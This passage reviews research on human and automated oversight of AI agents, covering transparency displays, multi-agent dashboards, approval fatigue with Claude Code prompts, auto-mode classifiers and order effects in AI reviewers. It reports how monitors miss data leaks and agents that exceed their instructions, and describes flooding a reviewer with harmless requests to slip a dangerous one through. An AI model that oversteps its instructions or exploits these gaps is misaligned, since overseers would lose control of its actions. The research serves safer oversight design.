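In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested how much of this information operators need. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent offered a preferred Plan A and a backup Plan B. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was the wrong choice in three of each eight. The errors arose from outside information, such as the commander's intent or new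 intelligence.

Bhaskara reports the results with reasoning and with uncertainty added, and the improvement over the basic display. The first-row values and the sensitivity scores (d') follow from those figures.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

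Reasoning helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Information about uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad plans. It raised correct rejections by 14 points, while the two-point rise in correct acceptances was not statistically significant. People therefore became better at telling good plans from bad, not just more suspicious. Response time and workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

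The reasons may have helped by showing which factors the agent had considered, so someone who had read the commander's message could see that the agent had missed it. Similarly, if the agent in the invoice task listed its reasons, a reviewer could notice that the instruction to send only totals wasn't among them.

The experiment's conditions favoured the richer displays, however, because the supporting information was always accurate. A language model's account of its reasons can be wrong, as the unsupported claims in coding agents' reports show. Participants also received a wrong recommendation in more than a third of missions, which probably kept them alert. The agent always preferred Plan A, so trust in the agent can't be separated from any effect of the plan's position or label.

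### When more information stops helping

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that an extra detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned, while also watching for threats and answering messages. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the recommendation, the reason and the time of the report behind it.

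In the first of two experiments, participants had information about hazards on their current route but not on the alternative. Those who saw a reason for the recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none, but complacency returned when the display also gave the time of the report. Bhaskara, reviewing an earlier publication of the RoboLeader work, reports that the three groups did not differ in how often they rejected good recommendations. The reason alone therefore seems to have improved participants' judgement rather than making them more likely to reject any recommendation.

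Trust ratings were a poor guide to performance. Bhaskara notes that people who saw only the reason trusted the agent least, and those who also saw the time trusted it most. A company that chose its dashboard by users' trust ratings might have picked the worse display.

In the second experiment, participants knew about hazards on both routes, and seeing the agent's reasons made little difference to their complacency. Showing the time of the report again appeared to do harm, since performance fell and people decided faster. Individual differences also mattered more. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from an ambiguous explanation.

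An operator who reads that a report is an hour old still has to work out whether the fog has cleared. Mercado and colleagues' display showed operators directly what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. That difference could explain why the extra information helped in one study and hurt in the other, although no experiment has compared the two forms. A dashboard line such as "last update: 1 hour ago" has the same problem as RoboLeader's time stamp. "No update for an hour, so the file may have changed" would be more useful.

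General statements of confidence may be less helpful than specific doubts. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose between an unmanned vehicle recommended by the system and an alternative. The recommendation was right 75 percent of the time. Participants were faster and more accurate when they had more information about how the system reached its recommendation. Adding that it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. When the stated confidence was lower, participants rejected more recommendations, including correct ones.

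Another vehicle experiment, reported by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. The information improved people's decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. People did seem to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation. This result seems to conflict with the finding by Jain and colleagues that fact-checkers relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its answer. The difference may be due to the tasks. Choosing a vehicle means weighing several factors, and a recommendation may show people how to combine them, whereas a single search result can settle a factual claim.

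Dashboards have to hide some of this information because a screen with ten agents can't show everything about each one. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from letting people choose how much to see, compared with a fixed display. In their first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. Showing more information did improve accuracy, so it's probably safer to show the reasons for a risky action by default than to wait for the reviewer to ask.

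In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) systematically reviewed 17 experiments on agent transparency published up to January 2021, about half of them military. They found a general trend towards better performance and situation awareness, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored an agent, which is what a person with a dashboard does much of the time.

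The review predates current language-model agents, and it compares the direction of results instead of pooling their size. In most of the vehicle experiments described here, the person got advice from a single source, even when it concerned several vehicles. The results are therefore better evidence about what to show after the reviewer selects an agent than about how to divide attention among many agents.

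### A design for language-model agents

Zhou (2025) proposes OrchVis, a dashboard for groups of language-model agents, and notes that researchers have studied how users oversee several agents far less than how they oversee one. The paper includes no user study, so there is no evidence yet that OrchVis helps people catch faults.

Zhou uses the example of a trip to San Francisco. An orchestrating agent turns the user's request into goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary, and the user can correct these goals before work begins. The orchestrator then assigns the work to specialised agents. The main screen shows progress towards each goal, while the assignments and lower-level goals stay hidden until the user opens them.

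In OrchVis, software called a verifier checks each goal against hard constraints, which the result must meet, and soft constraints, which are preferences. If it finds a conflict, such as a flight that overlaps with an evening show, it flags the goals involved. The user can open a panel that shows which agents' work conflicts and lists possible repairs, with the predicted progress, risk and cost of each. OrchVis pauses only the affected part of the plan, so the agent booking the hotel can continue.

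This layout includes all three levels of transparency, and its alerts cover relations between agents that a list of separate traces would hide. The reviewer also has little to do when things go well. Zhou wants the steps behind a completed goal to stay hidden because users tend to look at outcomes first and inspect the process only when a result seems wrong.

That is a sensible way to save attention, but it hides silent faults. In the invoice task, the verifier could catch the breach if the instruction to send only totals had become a hard constraint. If the orchestrator missed that instruction when it set the goals, the screen would show "report sent" as achieved and give the reviewer no reason to open the steps. The reviewer's best chance to prevent the breach is therefore to check the goals at the start. The verifier can also make mistakes, because it relies on a language model to extract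 facts from text and images.

OrchVis gives each goal both a yes-or-no mark for achievement and a score:

S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

Sorting goals by this score would be risky, because a goal that breaks a hard constraint can score higher than one that breaks none. The score depends on λ, which sets how much preferences count, and Zhou gives no value for it. If λ is 0.5, a goal that meets four of five hard constraints and both of its soft ones scores 0.8 + 0.5, or 1.3. A goal that meets all five hard constraints and one of two soft ones scores 1 + 0.25, or 1.25. A dashboard that put the lowest scores at the top would show the goal that broke no hard constraint above the one that did. Listing every broken hard constraint first, whatever the score, would avoid this.

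Most commercial agents in 2026 pause for approval, so Zhou's description of those in 2025, that most complete tasks with little or no user oversight, is too sweeping for current products. A pause draws the reviewer's attention to one agent's request, but does not by itself help the reviewer choose among several agents or see how their actions fit together.

### Which agent gets looked at first?

Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to choose the next robot for a person's attention. Each has a different weakness.

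| Who chooses | Effort of choosing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software shows each agent in turn | None | An urgent case waits for its turn |
| The reviewer chooses from an overview | Grows with the number of agents | The reviewer has to search and may choose badly |
| The software ranks agents by need | Almost none | A poor measure of need sends attention to the wrong place |

Olsen and Goodrich compare choosing which robot to show an operator to choosing which security camera to show a guard. If the screen shows each camera in turn, a quick intruder can slip past. If it shows the cameras with the most movement, waving trees fill the screen on a windy night. A ranking can also keep returning the operator to a robot with a broken wheel that nobody can fix remotely. They warn that such a ranking may do worse than showing each robot in turn. Ranking may also slow people down if they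 don't know why the software selected a robot, so an alert should include the reason.

A reasonably accurate ranking is still very valuable. Suppose a group of agents took 1,000 actions, 20 of them cumulative violations, and the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for single agents checked them as accurately as it did in their tests. It would flag about 17 of the violations and 41 harmless actions. A reviewer who opened those 58 actions would see most of the violations, while 58 actions chosen at random would include about one violation.

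The remaining three violations would be among roughly 940 actions without an alert, where the reviewer is least likely to look. If the reviewer also opened 50 of those at random, they would have only about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Random checks are therefore unlikely to catch any particular violation. Over many weeks, though, the reviewer could use them to estimate how often the alerts miss violations, which can't be worked out from the alerts alone.

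Colours can make flagged and unflagged agents seem more different than the evidence justifies. The red triangles had this effect on the radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues. A dashboard that turns an agent red at a risk score of 60 may lead reviewers to neglect one that scores 58. Showing the score or the reason beside the colour might not prevent this, since the triangles affected the radiologists even though they could also see the confidence scores.

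A green status is harder to interpret than a red one. It could mean that independent software checked the agent's work and found nothing wrong, that the agent itself reported success, or that nothing has checked the work at all. An agent that has crashed or lost its connection may also stay green if the dashboard changes colour only when it receives a report of a problem. Separate labels for "passed a check", "not checked" and "no recent update" would make these cases visible. The labels matter more for accuracy than for psychology, but they also affect where people look, because a reviewer with little time will probably skip anything green.

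Reliable agents may make the problem worse. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information as the automation becomes more reliable. When an agent has been green for weeks, its reviewer will often be right to look elsewhere. But its good record on ordinary invoices is weak evidence of what it will do after reading an attacker's note.

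The way a dashboard groups agents determines which connections a reviewer can see. Suppose one agent prepares report.csv and another handles the company's email. The first agent's status is "report ready" and the second's is "sending report to auditor". Both look normal, and a dashboard that groups agents by department or colour might place them far apart. If it grouped them by task and drew an arrow from the raw rows through the file to the email, the reviewer would have a better chance of noticing that the email leaks raw rows to the auditor. Wu and colleagues found that people noticed misdirected articles more often when a graph of a single agent's work showed where the data went. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a graph also helps when there are several agents.

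Ranking and grouping also can't make up for a slow response. If a reviewer checks ten agents in turn for one minute each, they will take about five minutes on average to return to an agent that goes wrong at a random moment. That may be soon enough to correct a draft report, but an email is sent in seconds, so the software has to hold it until the reviewer has checked the attachment.

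## What happens to scrutiny when approval requests keep coming?

Requiring approval for an agent's action prevents harm only if the reviewer checks the action. Scrutiny seems to fall as requests accumulate, but it can be poor from the start. In a large experiment by Anthropic, people rejected about 17 percent of clearly dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Researchers and companies disagree about whether to improve human review or reduce it.

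### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated alternative to approval prompts, was tested on the same commands.

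| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the 95 percent interval for human detection runs only from about 12 to 16 percent. Whether the testers behaved like ordinary users is less certain. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. People protecting their own code may check more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made the task easier.

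Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the figures to justify making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. An independent replication would be more convincing.

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful to begin with. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would have helped rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

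Even if repetition caused the decline, it may have changed the testers' criterion (how readily they approve) and not their sensitivity (how well they tell dangerous commands from harmless ones). Anthropic reports how often they rejected dangerous commands, but not how often they rejected harmless ones. If, for example, the rejection rate for harmless commands fell from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, a change in criterion would account for the whole decline. The dangerous commands would go through either way, but a warning might correct a change in criterion, while a loss of sensitivity might call for a break or a clearer prompt.

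Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would still have approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

One possible reason is that dangerous commands were rare in Anthropic's test, where each tester saw only one in a whole session. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were forbidden, and people rejected 45 percent of those even when they saw only a short description. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions went beyond what people had asked for, and people rejected 60 percent of those. However, the three studies also differed in their prompts, tasks and participants.

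### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39 percent of its plans. It treats this gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 7 percent rejection rate for prompts.

However, the 39 percent rejection rate for plans does not measure scrutiny. Users may reject a safe and competent plan because they prefer another approach, or because rejecting it is a convenient way to ask for a change. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, by contrast, participants said they trusted 87 percent of flawed plans. The 3 percent rejection rate for commands is just as hard to interpret. If only one command in 200 deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would reject fewer than real users do. The experiment is better evidence of inattention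 because the planted command was clearly dangerous, so approving it was a mistake.

Many users bypass some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program written in Python or JavaScript, which makes them almost unlimited. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

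Letting an agent act without prompts sometimes contributes to harm. Users had done so in 80 (28 percent) of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues analysed. That percentage is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. The figures come from different groups of users, but comparing them gives no reason to think that sessions without prompts go wrong more often than others.

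Software practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any product that relaxes its checks after repeated approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proven reliable. A tired reviewer's approvals would be a poor measure of reliability, so developers should look at whether the agent's actions turned out well.

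### Does asking less often help?

If repetition were the main problem, people who saw fewer prompts should make better decisions. Yan's study offers a limited test of this, with 113 participants in three groups supervising the same simulated day. The first group had to decide on all 18 actions. In the second, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions needed a person's approval. In the third, people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

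| | Approve every action | AI model screens actions | Users write rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The AI model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three required ones. People in this group saw about half as many prompts as the first group, and most of those prompts should have been rejected. They still blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so shorter queues might still help over a working day. But the study shows that sending the right actions to a person for review is not enough if the person then approves them.

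The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer than people who decided on each action individually (95 percent interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the AI-screened group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Unrequested actions went ahead mostly because people approved them when the agent asked, not because people had set careless rules. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The clearest missed opportunity to block such actions involved private information. A "never" rule would have blocked both unrequested attempts to read it without stopping any required work, but only 10 of the 35 people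 chose "never".

People who wrote rules approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the first group. Part of this gap is misleading, because people with a "never" rule did not see the prompts they would probably have refused. But a gap remains when every unrequested action is counted, including those that rules blocked, with 60 percent going ahead in the rules group and 40 percent in the first. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan's design can't test that explanation. The groups also differed in when and how they made decisions. Yan added more people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

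When shown examples before the task, some people said they would never allow certain actions. They later received 56 requests for those same actions and approved 24. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or the request may have been easier to accept once the agent was waiting. People in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so asking them how in control they felt would not have revealed the difference in protection.

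According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary of *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the choice of oversight strategy affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. Designers can apparently change which bad actions users encounter more easily than they can change how users respond.

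Turan argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that sending more actions to a reviewer can reduce safety, because the reviewer's attention is a limited resource. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten dangerous commands during a long session. A cautious filter sends the reviewer 200 requests, including all ten, spread evenly. A more selective filter sends 40 requests, including seven of the ten. If the reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, they will stop an average of 0.8 commands with the cautious filter and 1.2 with the selective one. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before a dangerous one. Turan concludes that a good filter has to limit how many requests it sends.

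### When should a long task pause for a check?

Software can choose the points in a task where a check is most useful, instead of reducing prompts by category. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models this choice using observations of eight people supervising agents. Participants usually checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps, corrected the first error they found, and waited for the agent to redo the work from there.

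Each of these four activities takes time. If the person last confirmed step i and next checks after step j, the expected time to a correct result is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. R(x) is the minimum expected time remaining once the person knows that every step up to x is right. "Diagnose" is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m one by one, and "redo" is the time the agent needs to repeat steps m to j. Checking more often adds confirmations but reduces the time spent diagnosing and redoing steps. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the final check.

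Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task. The agent's chances of getting the steps right are 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, provided that the earlier steps were right. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out correction time, because someone has to correct each error whenever they find it. Working through the formula gives these totals:

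| When the person checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 units |
| Only at the end | 9.7 units |
| After step 2, then at the end | 7.5 units |

The first two steps are the least reliable, and there is a 51 percent chance that at least one has gone wrong by the first check. If both are right, the remaining steps are reliable enough to check only at the end. If the person finds that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the best time for the next check is after step 3.

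To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks scheduled by the model, tasks took an average of 229 seconds, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Tasks took about 29 percent less time when the agent's error came early, 2 percent less when it came in the middle, and 4.5 percent more when it came late. People also spent 38 percent less time on each check, because they had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

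The comparison does not show whether this schedule beats other sensible ones, because participants used only this schedule and the check at the end. Six of each person's seven tasks also contained an error, which probably kept people alert. The model assumes that a person who checks a faulty result always recognises the fault. In the first study, eight people who were looking for errors still failed to identify them in 5 of 40 trials. The assumption would be badly wrong for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, so the predicted savings would be unreliable.

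The model also minimises time without accounting for harm. If an agent handles invoices correctly 99 percent of the time and can redo a report in seconds, the fastest schedule may be a single check at the end. By then, the agent has already emailed the raw rows to the auditor. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk when weighing a mistake, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. In the invoice task, that check would come immediately before the email.

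### Better human review, or less of it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) believe, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system can do alone, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think companies should design agents around what reviewers need in order to think well.

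The proposed changes involve both the software and the job. The software could make people record their own view first, a form of cognitive forcing, or present a whole unit of work for review at once instead of interrupting for each action. Employers could provide breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the agent's output or have to meet targets that reward speed.

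Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many a reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. Repeating it over several weeks could give an employer a useful measure of each reviewer. If 20 dangerous commands were planted, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of them would find about 3, and one who catches 80 percent would find 16. Planted errors might also keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, although that result was tentative. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to improve their scores instead of their reviews.

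Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as a signal of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce such output. This risk is plausible but has not been measured. Much of their case rests on research into other kinds of automation and on users' own accounts, and they do not test their proposals together.

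Anthropic would let software make most routine decisions. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. In tests described in Anthropic's earlier article, it blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

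Data from real sessions also seem to favour the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The harm ratings also came from an AI model. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often such actions occur in either mode overall.

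The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for properties that do not require judgement. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also takes a middle position. It recommends human decisions at points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with batch review and help from AI.

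Whether people will be ready for the few decisions that software leaves to them is still disputed. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason for doubt. Testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review of every command would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. However, those testers were also working through a stream of routine prompts, which auto mode removes. Yan's AI-screened group reviewed a shorter list of more suspicious items and did no better, but its members were not trained reviewers and faced no real consequences.

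The experiment also provides little evidence about the redesigned review that Mitchell and colleagues want, because it compared the classifier with ordinary prompts. Reviewers might do far better than 13.6 percent if they saw the user's restriction beside the file's contents, had time to read both and knew that some requests were planted.

The software's response to a suspicious action also matters. In Yan's study, the AI model referred the action to the user, who often approved it. Auto mode usually blocks the action and lets the agent look for a safer way, so a tired user has fewer chances to approve it. But after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then takes over at a difficult moment, perhaps after hours without following the work, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge.

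### Do AI reviewers escape order effects?

An AI reviewer does not get tired after 50 prompts, and Anthropic found that auto mode's detection rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. But the order in which an AI reviewer sees evidence may still affect its judgment.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events. An agent's first search returned three short documents. One supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer and one was neutral. The researchers swapped the positions of the two non-neutral documents and changed nothing else. Each agent could make three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

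Putting the misleading document first made agents more likely to adopt the wrong answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points, and the researchers detected it in nine of the ten models. Too many responses were missing to be sure about the tenth, Anthropic's Fable 5. More capable models were also affected, with an increase of 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models seemed to go wrong in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right one, but in 43 percent of the trials in which it didn't. Its main problem therefore seems to have been stopping too soon. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66 percent of trials even after opening the right document, so more reading would not have been enough.

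When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the researchers detected an order effect in only one of the ten. This suggests giving an AI reviewer the relevant record all at once rather than letting it search and decide when to stop. In the invoice task, a reviewer that searches the log might first find a line describing report.csv as a "summary" and approve the email before reaching the line about raw rows. The comparison is imperfect because the models that received everything at once also had no documents to open, and the researchers shuffled the rest of the evidence. The documents were only about 18 words long, so a long log could produce different results.

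Bansal and colleagues report a related effect in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for customers looked for restaurants or contractors, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for one of the proposals they received. The customers' agents tended to accept early proposals. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how agents choose between offers such as hotel bookings, describes the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly over offering better quality.

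More choice also made the agents' purchases worse. When the market returned 100 search results instead of three, the value customers received fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early. An agent that buys as soon as it sees an acceptable offer would behave the same way, so this may not be anchoring. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

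Neither study tested whether an AI model would approve another agent's action. A reviewer usually judges one proposal and can reject it, while these agents had to find an answer or choose a seller. The results still give developers a reason to test AI reviewers by presenting the same evidence in different orders.

Anthropic's work on its classifier resembles approval more closely, although it concerns what the reviewer reads rather than the order. The classifier became worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's instructions when Anthropic let it read the agent's own messages and the results of its tools. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's account to influence the verdict. Without that material, however, the classifier can't tell whether an agent found a file's name in the records or made it up. In the invoice task, it would see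 the instruction to send only totals and the command that created report.csv, but not the vendor's note or the rows the agent had read. It could catch the breach only if the command itself showed that the file would contain raw rows.
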